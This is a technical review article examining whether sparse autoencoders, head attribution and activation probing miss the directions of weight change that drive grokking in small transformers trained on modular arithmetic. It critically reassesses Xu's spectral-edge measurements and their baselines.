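# Do sparse autoencoders, head attribution and activation probing miss the directions that drive learning?

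## The three tools, the test task and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what quantities a trained neural network computes to arrive at its outputs, and how its weights, the numbers set by training, produce those quantities. Sparse autoencoders, head attribution and activation probing are three of its standard methods. Each describes a network at one moment, usually after training, through its internal state or its components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of work with behavioural testing, which treats the network as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs.

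Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, reported a case in which these methods found no pattern. Xu trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on modular arithmetic, compared the attention weights from one training step to the next, and isolated the few directions along which they moved most. The directions did not belong to any one attention head. Shifting the weights slightly along them changed the network's internal activity diffusely, and a sparse autoencoder found no more in common between them than between random directions. But the size of the change varied with the input, and for addition and multiplication it rose and fell across the inputs in a regular wave.

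If the same held for large models, comparing sparse autoencoder features before and after extra training could miss the main change. Researchers already make such comparisons to find out what the training added, and Barez and colleagues describe them as a way to catch unwanted behaviour before release. Xu's results cover networks of about 290,000 weights on tasks whose algebra was known beforehand, and Xu calls the extension to language models an open question.

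### The three tools

A transformer first turns each input symbol into a vector, a list of numbers (128 of them in Xu's networks). Each layer reads this running vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it using two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the input to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. A final matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, per possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The values in the residual stream, heads and neurons for a particular input are called activations. They differ from input to input, whereas the network's weights change only during training.

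A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons makes a poor list of what a network distinguishes. The method assumes instead that each activation vector is roughly the sum of a few directions from a much larger stock. Its input is a large sample of activation vectors x from one place in the network. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, the computation has two steps:

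z = TopK(E(x − u))

x̂ = Dz + u

Here u is a learned offset, E (the encoder) is a matrix that gives every dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, scores of 0.2, 3.1, 0.9 and 2.4 become 0, 3.1, 0 and 2.4. The columns of D (the decoder) are the dictionary entries, and Dz is their sum, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts E, D and u to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Instead of fixing k, older SAEs add a penalty on the total size of the scores, which has the side effect of shrinking all of them towards zero.

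The result is a dictionary and, for each input, a short list of active entries. The dictionary can be very large, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate an entry and tries to say what they share. The error term does not measure how the network produced x or what it does with x afterwards.

Head attribution assigns a behaviour to particular attention heads. The researcher picks an input, a head and a measure M of performance, such as the logit of the right answer, runs the network normally, runs it again with the head's output replaced, and takes the difference:

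s = M(normal run) − M(run with the head replaced)

Replacing the head's output with zero or with its average output removes whatever the head contributed for that input, and is called ablation. Replacing it with the same head's output on an altered input is usually called activation patching. A large s means that the performance depended on that head, and measuring s over many inputs gives a ranking of heads. Ablation experiments showed, for example, that small attention-only transformers rely on "induction heads", which look back to an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what followed it.

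The term also covers a calculation that doesn't require running the network. Each head has its own weight matrices, so one can take any change in the weights and calculate what share of its squared length falls within each head. Xu used this second form.

A probe starts from activations and a quantity that the researcher has chosen in advance. For a linear probe the prediction is

ŷ = g(Wh + v)

where h is the activation vector and the researcher fits W and v on labelled examples. The function g does nothing when the quantity is a number; when it is a category, g turns scores into probabilities. In a network that adds, one could train a probe to read from the residual stream whether the first number is even. The output is an accuracy on examples held back from the fitting, plus the directions in W along which the probe reads the quantity. High accuracy shows that the information is there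 to read. It does not show, as Barez and colleagues stress, that the later layers read it. Xu's test on activations was a relative of this method and involved no trained probe: it measured, roughly, how many independent directions the disturbance filled.

### Addition modulo 97

Addition modulo p, or clock arithmetic, means adding two numbers and subtracting p if the sum is p or more. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), a study of the algorithms that networks learn for this task, gives the example of a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. With p = 97, there are 97 possible answers and 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions, few enough to run a network on all of them.

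Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) made tasks of this type a standard test bed in *Grokking*. They gave the network each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing about the symbol for 8 marked it as one more than 7. The network could learn the order of the numbers only from the answers. They compared training on part of the table and testing on the rest to solving a Sudoku.

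Grokking is their name for what some of these networks went on to do. In one run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half showed very little movement until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The network had memorised its half of the table early, and acquired a rule that covered unseen pairs only much later. Power and colleagues found that weight decay, a steady pull of all the weights towards zero during training, helped more than any other adjustment they tried: it more than halved the data needed compared with most of them. (The million-step run had no weight decay. They left it out to show how late the rise can come.)

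The length of the delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, explaining that larger shares remove the delay in its set-up. Xu trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer and strong weight decay on half the table, and counted an operation as grokked if test accuracy passed 95% within 5,000 steps. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² qualified. This criterion does not require a long plateau, so "grokking" is a somewhat looser term in Xu's results than in the run just described.

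### How a network adds on a circle

Modular addition is a good test task because researchers know in detail how a trained network can do it. The classic account is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which explains how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113.

A clock face shows most of the idea. If the numbers 0 to 11 are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. So 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The wrap-around that makes modular addition awkward on a number line happens automatically on a circle.

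The network stores a point on a circle as two numbers, a cosine and a sine, and it works on several circles at once. A circle's frequency k is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds round it before returning to the start. Writing w for 2πk/p, the steps for inputs a and b are these:

1. The embedding matrix, which turns symbols into vectors, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
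2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the position of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The cosine and sine of wc are fixed numbers for each c, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The network adds the results for its different frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

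The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so a single circle would in principle be enough. The trouble is the margin. On the clock, the wrong answers 1 and 3 are each 30 degrees off and score 0.87. On a circle with 97 positions the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, a lead of 0.002 for the right one. A second frequency fixes this, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle lie far apart on another. Take a clock circle of frequency 5, where each step is 150 degrees. There 8 sits at 120 degrees and 6 at 180, and their sum, 300 degrees, is again the place of 2. The scores of all twelve candidates for 8 + 6 come out as follows:

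| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in this way.

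They found the algorithm by inspecting weights and activations. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding matrix and found that only six frequencies had substantial weight. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The map from the MLP's neurons to the logits essentially used only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When they projected the neurons' activations onto each of these directions, a single wave in a + b accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. Of the 512 individual neurons, 433 closely followed one frequency.

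Ablations confirmed this interpretation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits significantly raised the network's loss (its error measure), while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. So in this task, someone who thinks to look for waves can understand the finished network's internal state. The analysis took much manual effort and did not use an SAE.

*The Clock and the Pizza* showed that networks with a similar architecture often add by a different procedure, and that which procedure they use changes sharply as width and attention strength vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both procedures as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, so whether two networks "do the same thing" depends partly on the level of detail at which they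 are compared.

Networks also vary in which frequencies they use. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simpler two-layer networks, without attention, on addition modulo 23. They found that each neuron settled on one frequency, which depended on its random starting weights, and that the 512 neurons together covered all eleven available frequencies. Xu cites Nanda and colleagues for a frequency of 25 in addition modulo 97 and sees the same frequency in the directions of weight change, but Nanda and colleagues' main network worked modulo 113 and used the five frequencies listed above. If starting weights have a similar influence in transformers, a frequency shared by two separately trained networks would prove little anyway, although the wave form can carry over from one network to another.

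### Two kinds of description and two things to explain

A representational description specifies what information a network's internal states hold and how it is arranged, for example "the embedding places each number on five circles." A functional description specifies the mapping from inputs to outputs that a network, a part of it or a change in its weights carries out, for example "the attention and MLP layers take the positions of a and b on a circle and return the position of a + b." Both examples are true of Nanda and colleagues' network, and their account needs both, because the first doesn't include the fact that the network adds the angles. Barez and colleagues draw the contrast on the same task when they note that a learned rotation relates more directly to the addition algorithm than does a collection of features, each tied to a particular state.

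It is easy to move from one kind of description to the other without evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two gaps that an argument has to close. First, an activation may contain information that no later computation uses, and a probe alone cannot rule this out. Second, even when an intervention such as ablation shows that a component matters, the result may fit several accounts of what the component does.

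Changes to a network can also be described functionally. A small change to the weights alters the network's response to some inputs more than to others, and the pattern of those alterations over all 9,409 pairs is itself a function of a and b. Xu calls a strong direction of weight change a functional mode when its pattern follows the algebra of the task. This description does not specify which neurons or heads are involved.

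One may also want to know either how a trained network computes its answers or which changes to its weights during training gave it that ability. Xu describes the difference by saying that "circuit analysis describes the destination; spectral edge analysis describes the trajectory." He and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Their answer to the second is that frequencies compete within each neuron, and the one with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phase outgrows the rest. This could not be inferred from the finished weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the ability of waves to represent modular addition does not imply that training must find them.

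Knowing a network's final solution can help trace how it developed during training. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they measured how well the network would have done at earlier stages using those frequencies alone, and found that this measure began to improve long before test accuracy did. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the data, built the wave algorithm until about pass 9,400 with no visible gain on unseen pairs, and then shed the memorised answers, which is when test accuracy jumped. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found something similar in plain MLPs. Wrong labels in the training data had held the trained networks to 0.4% accuracy, but idealised networks built from the phases of their learned waves reached 95.8%. Both studies could track the structure's growth only because the solution was already known, and neither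 identifies the weight changes that produced it.

Ablating parts of a finished network does not identify the directions that drive learning either. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads. Removing one from a trained model shows that the model needs it now, but not whether the model gained the associated ability because the head formed. To test that, researchers had to intervene on training. They changed the architecture so that the necessary circuit could form more easily. The ability then appeared earlier in deep models, and it also appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never acquire it.

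A tool built to explain how a finished network computes may fail to explain a weight change without being defective. Each entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a direction in the residual stream, which is 128 numbers in Xu's networks. A weight change in the same networks is 131,072 numbers, one for every attention weight, and it shows up in the residual stream only through its effect on how the network processes each input. SAE training favors entries that help reconstruct the current network's activations, so it would not favor an entry that represented a weight change unless that entry also helped with reconstruction. If no such entry appears, the SAE may still describe the finished network well. The missing entry becomes a problem when someone follows the SAE's features through training and concludes, because they have barely moved, that the network has learned nothing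 important.

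## How the main directions of weight change are found and what they do

Xu finds the strong directions from the weights alone, then runs the network to see which inputs are affected by a shift along each direction.

### The networks

Xu trained networks of one design, the two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights, on six operations modulo 97: a + b, a − b, a × b, a² + b², a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab. Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes the set-up most fully. Each network computes its scores for the 97 possible answers from the residual stream at the first position. Xu used strong weight decay and AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that converts the gradient of the error into a weight change).

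Each operation had three runs with different random seeds. Test accuracy reached 90% after roughly 1,900 steps for a² + b², 2,600 for multiplication, 2,900 for addition and 3,400 for subtraction. It never passed 78% on a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab. Xu also trained on every operation without weight decay. Of the 36 runs in total, the 12 on the four learnable operations with weight decay all grokked, and the other 24 were controls.

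### From weight updates to a few directions

The analysis covers only the attention weights. Each layer has four attention matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, so there are 131,072 weights in all, and θ_t stands for the list of them at time t. An update is the difference between two successive saved copies:

δ_t = θ_(t+1) − θ_t

The copies can be many training steps apart. Xu's *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026), a later analysis of the same network design, uses copies 25 steps apart, so 20 successive updates cover 500 steps. That is about a sixth of the time the addition network needs to generalise.

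The extraction then takes four steps:

1. Stack 20 successive updates as the rows of a matrix X, which has 20 rows and 131,072 columns.
2. Compute the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ. This is a 20 × 20 table in which the entry for row i and column j is the dot product of updates i and j. The entry is large when the two updates point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular.
3. Find the eigenvalues of G and order them from largest to smallest. The k-th eigenvalue, σ_k², is the amount of squared movement in the window that lies along the k-th direction. The direction itself, in the space of weights, is v_k = Xᵀu_k / σ_k, where u_k is the matching eigenvector.
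4. Find the k for which the ratio σ_k / σ_(k+1) is largest. This is the spectral edge, and the directions v_1 to v_k lie above it.

Suppose a network had only two weights, and two updates changed them by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot product of each update with itself is 10 and with the other is 8, so G has the rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). Its eigenvalues are 18 and 2. The first direction is the change in the first weight, which is the same in both updates. The second is the change in the second weight, which the second update reverses. The values of σ are the square roots of the eigenvalues, about 4.2 and 1.4, a ratio of 3.

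When examining individual directions, Xu counts v_1, v_2 and v_3 as edge directions and v_4 and v_5 as weaker ones. Including v_2 and v_3 is partly a convention, because step 4 does not always put the boundary after v_3. Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) gives run-by-run figures that use windows of 10 updates and weight each ratio by the size of σ_k. In these figures, the edge falls after the first direction at the end of 9 of the 12 grokking runs, including all four runs with the seed that Xu later used for the Fourier spectra.

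### What happens to the gap during training

Xu tracks the gap over time using the difference between the second and third eigenvalues, σ_2² − σ_3². In one addition run it fell from 14.7 early in training to 0.63 at the grokking step. The falls in the 12 grokking runs ranged from 15-fold to 110-fold and averaged 40-fold. Only one of 12 matched controls, trained on the same four operations without weight decay, showed a fall. That network, trained on a² + b², eventually grokked at step 41,700, so it is a poor counterexample. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), also by Xu, adds six networks that each learned two or three operations at once, and reports a fall in all 18 grokking runs and 1 of 18 matched controls.

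The record is consistent, but the meaning of a falling gap is less clear. Xu interprets it as the second direction losing its lead over the third. But the gap is a difference of squares, so it also falls when all the updates get smaller. If the second and third eigenvalues go from 20 and 5 to 2 and 0.5, the gap shrinks tenfold while the second direction stays twice as strong as the third, measured by σ. The ratio at the edge doesn't have this problem, and it was larger early in training in the networks without weight decay, at 2.58 against 1.40 in Xu's figures. Xu's explanation is that a network that only memorises keeps making similar updates. A pronounced edge therefore does not show that a network is learning the rule.

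### Turning a direction into a function of the input

The eigenvalues measure how much the weights moved along a direction. To find out what the movement does, Xu adds a small multiple ε of v_k to the attention weights and runs the network on the input pairs. With h(a, b; θ) for the residual stream on the pair (a, b), the perturbation response is

f_k(a, b) = ‖h(a, b; θ + εv_k) − h(a, b; θ)‖²

For each pair, f_k is the squared length of the change in the residual stream, so it measures how far the residual stream moved but not in which direction. For a 97 × 97 table of questions, f_k gives a 97 × 97 table of numbers, which Xu claims has a simple pattern.

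To test for a pattern, Xu groups the pairs by a quantity q that suits the task. For addition, q is the sum modulo 97, so each of the 97 groups contains 97 pairs. Write f̄(q) for the average response in group q. A Fourier transform gives the power at each frequency ω, and the Fourier concentration F is the largest share:

P(ω) = |Σ_q f̄(q) e^(−2πiωq/97)|²

F = max P(ω) / (P(1) + P(2) + … + P(48))

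F would be 1 for a perfect single wave and 1/48, or 0.021, if all 48 frequencies had equal power. Xu uses 0.021 as the baseline, which is low because F is the largest of the 48 shares. If the 97 averages were random noise, F would be about 0.09 on average, so a value of 0.10 or 0.15 is weak evidence of a wave.

Xu published spectra for one seed, from networks that had already grokked:

| Operation | Pairs grouped by | Main frequencies of v_1, v_2, v_3 | Highest F | More concentrated than weaker directions? |
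|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | Sum | 26, 26, 25 | 0.40 | Yes |
| a × b | Sum of discrete logarithms | 29, 29, 29 | 0.32 | Yes |
| a − b | Difference | 16, 6, 32 | 0.19 | No |
| a² + b² | Five groupings tried | No clear peak | About 0.15 | No |

### Addition

For addition, the third direction has the highest concentration, 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the first and 0.16 for the second. A finer analysis supports the idea of a wave in the sum. For the first direction, Xu took the change in the residual stream before squaring it and isolated the component that accounted for most of its variation. That component had a concentration of 0.67, at frequency 26. When Xu gave a and b separate frequencies instead of grouping by their sum, the power was concentrated where both frequencies were 26, as a wave in a + b requires.

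Xu's description of this as a collapse to a single mode is slightly too strong. As Xu acknowledges, more than half of the power is at other frequencies even in the best case. Waves of frequency 25 and 26 are also uncorrelated over the 97 sums, because their phase difference goes through a full cycle.

### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

For multiplication, grouping the pairs by their product reveals almost no pattern. None of the first three directions has a concentration above 0.11, and their strongest frequencies are scattered (5, 19 and 38). The pattern appears only after a change of variable that turns multiplication into addition.

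Ordinary logarithms do this for ordinary numbers, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Modular arithmetic has an equivalent. Take the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7, and multiply repeatedly by 3, starting from 1. The sequence is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. It passes through every number once, so 3 is called a generator, and the discrete logarithm of a number is the power of 3 that produces it:

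| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The logarithms of 2 and 4 are 2 and 4, so the logarithm of their product is 2 + 4 = 6. The sequence repeats after six steps, so logarithms work modulo 6, and 6 becomes 0. The number with logarithm 0 is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 is also 1 modulo 7. Likewise, the logarithms of 5 and 6 are 5 and 3, which add up to 8, or 2 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 2 is 2, and 5 × 6 = 30 is also 2 modulo 7.

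Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers relabelled. A network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input favours the usual order, and the network can place the numbers on a circle in order of their logarithms. For modulus 97, Xu uses the generator 5 and logarithms modulo 96. Zero has no logarithm, so this method leaves out the 193 pairs that contain a zero.

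When the pairs are regrouped by the sum of their logarithms, all three leading directions peak at frequency 29. The first direction's concentration rises from 0.054 to 0.32, a factor of 5.9, and the average increase across the three is 2.7-fold. As a reverse check, Xu used logarithms for the addition network, which cut its concentration to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its former value. So the change of variable doesn't produce waves wherever it is applied.

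### Subtraction and the sum of squares

For subtraction modulo 97, the three leading directions peak at three different frequencies, and their average concentration is 0.16, the same as for the weaker directions. This is unexpected because subtracting b is the same as adding 97 − b, so subtraction differs from addition only in how the second number is labelled, and the same circles solve both. Xu reports this as a negative result and suggests that the pattern may involve several waves or a grouping not yet tried. The result counts against the broader claim that a task's algebra determines how simple the pattern is, since subtraction is algebraically as simple as addition.

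Xu tried five representations for a² + b². The first two were the output itself and its discrete logarithm. Two more used the factorization (a + 22b)(a − 22b), which holds modulo 97 because 22² equals −1, and took the sum and the difference of the factors' logarithms. The fifth gave the two inputs separate frequencies. None produced a dominant wave. The strongest frequencies held between 0.10 and 0.15 of the power, about as much as in the weaker directions and not far above what noise would give. The factored version showed that the response depended more on which pair of inputs produced an output than on the output's value.

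Xu then tested whether this network combines addition and multiplication, as the identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab would allow. A regression predicted the change in the residual stream from waves in a + b, waves in the sum of the logarithms, and cross-terms (products of one wave of each type). The two sets of waves together explained at most 4% of the variance, and adding the cross-terms raised this to 16%.

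Xu takes the fourfold increase as a sign of composition specific to a² + b², but the results for the other tasks weaken that reading. Cross-terms also raised the explained variance from 18–31% to 29–40% for addition and from 12–27% to 23–37% for multiplication, so the gain in percentage points is about the same in all three tasks. The increase for a² + b² looks large mainly because the starting figure was so small, and 84% of the variance for that task remains unexplained.

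### Several operations in one network

Xu also trained one network with shared layers to do addition, multiplication and a² + b². For a² + b², the concentration at frequency 26 rose from 0.09 to 0.20, and 26 replaced 17 as the strongest frequency. The addition network's main frequency is also 26, so Xu concludes that the shared network reuses the wave it learned for addition to compute a² + b². Xu suggests that such waves are reusable building blocks.

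A simpler possibility is that a strong direction contains changes made for addition, because updates to shared layers serve all three operations at once. A shift along that direction would then disturb the shared residual stream in a pattern typical of addition, even if the network didn't use that pattern to calculate a² + b². One could separate the two explanations by removing frequency 26 from the network and checking whether its answers for a² + b² get worse. Xu instead proposes training a² + b² alongside only addition or only multiplication to see which operation passes on which frequency.

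A second measurement fits the idea that strong directions are shared. Xu calculated how closely the gradient of the error on each question lined up with a given direction, and from this how evenly the operations used that direction. The score runs from 1/T, when only one of T operations uses the direction, to 1, when all use it equally. Directions above the edge scored 0.8 to 0.9, and those below it scored 0.3 to 0.5. This gap is expected if updates that help several operations add up while updates that help only one do not, and it doesn't show that one operation's calculation depends on another's.

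### Whether the patterns belong to the strong directions

The spectra in the table come from networks that had finished learning and already compute with waves. A weight change that slightly strengthens one of these waves alters the residual stream most for inputs where the wave is large, so the response tends to repeat with the same period as the wave, whatever role the change had in training. If that is the whole explanation, f_k shows which frequencies the trained network uses, and almost any change to its attention weights might show them.

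Some of Xu's own results suggest that the frequency is not specific to the strong directions. In the addition network, the fifth direction also peaks at 26, although it is below the edge. The fourth peaks at 8, with 26 second, and its concentration of 0.18 is higher than the second direction's 0.16. On average, though, the strong directions are more concentrated (0.29 against 0.18). *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) applied the same measurement to networks that track the nesting depth of brackets, and there strong and weak directions all peaked at the same frequency. Xu's explanation is that the task has only one such pattern and every direction shows it.

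Random directions would be a better control than the weaker directions, which training also produced. At each input, the average of f_k over random weight shifts of a fixed small size is proportional to the network's overall sensitivity to weight changes. The concentration of 0.40 along v_3 would support Xu's interpretation much less if that sensitivity already followed a wave of frequency 26, and much more if it were nearly flat across inputs.

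Xu reports no such control for concentration, only comparisons with the uniform value of 0.021 and with the weaker directions. Xu does use random directions in the test of sparse autoencoders and in a later paper, where shifts along the strong update directions changed the network's local input-output behaviour about three to nine times as much as random shifts did. That comparison measures only the size of the effect, and a strong direction could have nine times the effect of a random one with the same pattern over the inputs.

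The result for multiplication doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that the response has real structure, which the right change of variable reveals, but a random shift in the same network might reveal that structure too. The timing of the peak for addition is some further evidence. The first direction already had a sharp peak at frequency 25 around the time of grokking, with power 32.8 times the uniform level. But a measurement at that point may come too late to show that the direction created the wave, because Nanda and colleagues' network built its waves well before its test accuracy rose. Measuring random and strong directions side by side from the start of training would be more informative.

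### Language models

Xu also looked for the gap in two larger models (*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, 2026). One has 51 million parameters and was trained from four seeds on a collection of simple stories. The other is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which Xu followed through late training and a switch to a different collection of text. Xu saved the weights every 200 steps, so a window of 10 updates spans 2,000 steps. In the smaller model, the ratio of the second σ to the third peaked at 1.75 on average. It rose while the model was improving fastest, levelled off, and dropped at about step 7,500 in every run. In GPT-2, the ratio of the third σ to the fourth peaked at only about 1.13, but it changed within 200 to 400 steps of the switch in training text.

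The location of the edge depends on how it is defined. For GPT-2, Xu compared all the ratios and picked the one that best followed the validation loss (the error on held-out text), with a correlation of 0.87. Choosing the ratio this way makes a high correlation likely. In Xu's other analysis, the largest ratio, which is the definition in step 4, most often comes after the first direction rather than the second in the small model, and after the second rather than the third in GPT-2. Xu concedes that for GPT-2 the gap has no practical advantage over watching the validation loss.

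These measurements concern only the updates. Xu did not shift either language model along its strong directions and record the response across inputs, so there is no evidence yet on whether the directions have a simple pattern across inputs. Such a test would be manageable, because random projection can compress each update to about 100 numbers while preserving the relevant ratio to within 6 or 7% on average, and a sample of texts could replace the complete table of questions.

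Knowing what to group the inputs by is much harder. For modular arithmetic, the algebra indicates how to group them, but structure appeared only with the right grouping. Someone who examined the multiplication network without using logarithms would have measured 0.054 in the first direction and reasonably concluded that it had no structure. For a² + b², five attempts failed even though the exact formula was known. Xu regards finding the right grouping as the main unsolved problem, and suggests testing whether the strong directions in a language model align with grammatical structure or with semantic roles, such as who did what to whom.

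## The three tests in which the standard tools failed

Xu ran one test for each tool on the strong update directions v_1, v_2 and v_3. Each test starts from a guess about what such a direction might be: growth in one attention head, a simple movement of the activations, or a change in sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that the directions have in common.

### Attention heads

If training were building up one head, most of the weight movement would lie inside that head. To test this, Xu divided each direction into blocks and calculated head purity, the largest share of the direction's squared length found in any one block. The formula treats each head's four matrices as separate blocks, so two layers of four heads give 32 blocks of 4,096 weights each. Head purity was about 0.14 for all three directions in all four operations. Xu compares this with 1/8, or 0.125, and concludes that the directions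 are spread over all the heads.

That baseline doesn't fit the formula. An equal share is 1/8 when there are eight pieces, one for each whole head, but 1/32 when there are 32 blocks. The wording leaves open which of the two Xu computed, because the formula takes the maximum over matrix types while the baseline comes with the remark "marginalizing over matrix type", which means adding the four matrices of a head together. The two possibilities have quite different implications:

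| What 0.14 measures | Pieces | Equal share | 0.14 relative to equal share | Most that one head could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest whole head | 8 | 0.125 | 1.1 times | 0.14 |
| Largest single matrix of a head | 32 | 0.031 | 4.5 times | 0.56 |

If 0.14 is the share of a whole head, the conclusion stands. A random direction would give about 0.127, so the excess is probably real but small. If 0.14 is the share of a single matrix, 3% of the attention weights account for a seventh of the movement. A random direction would give about 0.033 in that case, and the head containing the matrix could hold more than half of the direction.

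A direction could get close to the reported score without favouring any head. If all the movement were in one type of matrix and spread evenly over the eight heads, each of those eight blocks would hold 0.125. Publishing the 32 shares would show whether this is the case. On either calculation, no direction lies within a single head.

An even spread could also come from the optimizer. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so weights that hardly affect the error can move about as far as weights that affect it a lot. Weight decay then shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. Xu measured how much weight decay contributed to movement along v_1 in networks that track bracket nesting and networks that translate commands into actions. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement in the first task and 89% in the second. At grokking, its share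 fell to 5% and 0.2%, and weight decay supplied the rest. A direction that consists almost entirely of weight decay is the network's own weights with the sign reversed, so a head's share of it depends only on the size of that head's weights. Xu describes the gradient's share as high in modular arithmetic but gives no figure.

Unlike ablation, head purity also doesn't show whether the network's performance depends on a head. A head can change a lot without contributing to the answer. In Nanda and colleagues' one-layer network, two of the four heads computed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency, while the other two mostly made the input embeddings larger in the residual stream. Head purity could easily miss this difference, because all four heads had to change during training.

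*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports a similar lack of localization for another training signal, the commutator norm, which measures how much the order of two operations matters. In its head-by-head analysis, the change appeared at the level of whole layers. This result is consistent with a diffuse process, but the analysis is also a measurement on weights and doesn't show what any head does.

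### Activations

A direction that is spread over many heads could still have a simple effect. It might, for example, enlarge one of the circles on which the network places its numbers, which would move the residual stream in only two dimensions. Xu recorded the change in the residual stream for many inputs and calculated how many dimensions the changes filled, using the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j)

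Here p_j is the share of the total squared change that lies along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38 because the second direction adds little. The maximum for a residual stream of 128 numbers is 128. Xu found an effective rank of about 40 for every direction and every operation.

This rules out a change confined to one circle or to five circles, which would fill at most ten dimensions. One direction could still dominate, because many small shares in the other directions raise the effective rank. If one direction held 37% of the change and the other 127 split the rest equally, the effective rank would be 41.

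Xu's own results for addition suggest that the main component deserves attention. The cleanest wave in the study, with a concentration of 0.67, came from the main component of the change along v_1, a direction in activation space.

As with the Fourier concentration, Xu gives no figure for random weight shifts, so the 40 may just reflect how this network responds to any disturbance.

The test has little bearing on probing. A probe predicts only one chosen quantity from the activations, so it can succeed no matter how many dimensions the rest of the information in them takes up.

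Xu's regression is closer to a probe, but it runs in the opposite direction, predicting the change in the residual stream from waves in the inputs. In the addition network, waves in a + b explained 17% to 29% of the change, and waves in the sum of the discrete logarithms explained 2%. In the multiplication network, waves in the sum of the logarithms explained 11% to 26%, and waves in a + b explained 2%. An activation-level method could therefore tell the two operations apart once it was given the right quantities to test.

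### Sparse autoencoder features

For the third test, Xu trained an SAE on the residual stream of each network after grokking. Each SAE had a dictionary of 512 entries, of which 32 could be active at once. Xu shifted the weights along each strong direction and listed the 20 entries whose activity changed most. Xu then measured the overlap between each pair of lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of entries on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

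The overlap index ranged from 0.25 for addition to 0.60 for subtraction. For two lists of 20, an index of 0.25 means they share 8 entries, and 0.60 means they share 15. Two lists drawn at random from the 512 entries would share fewer than one on average, for an index of about 0.02. Compared with that, even the addition result looks like strong evidence of shared features.

However, the random-draw baseline is wrong because entries are not all equally likely to appear on a list. Some SAE entries are active on many inputs or take large values, and almost any disturbance will change those most. Xu therefore repeated the procedure with 50 random directions in weight space. The average overlap among these directions ranged from 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the operation, and in each operation the strong directions overlapped no more than the random ones. The apparent sharing came from the dictionary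 and the network, so learning is not needed to explain it.

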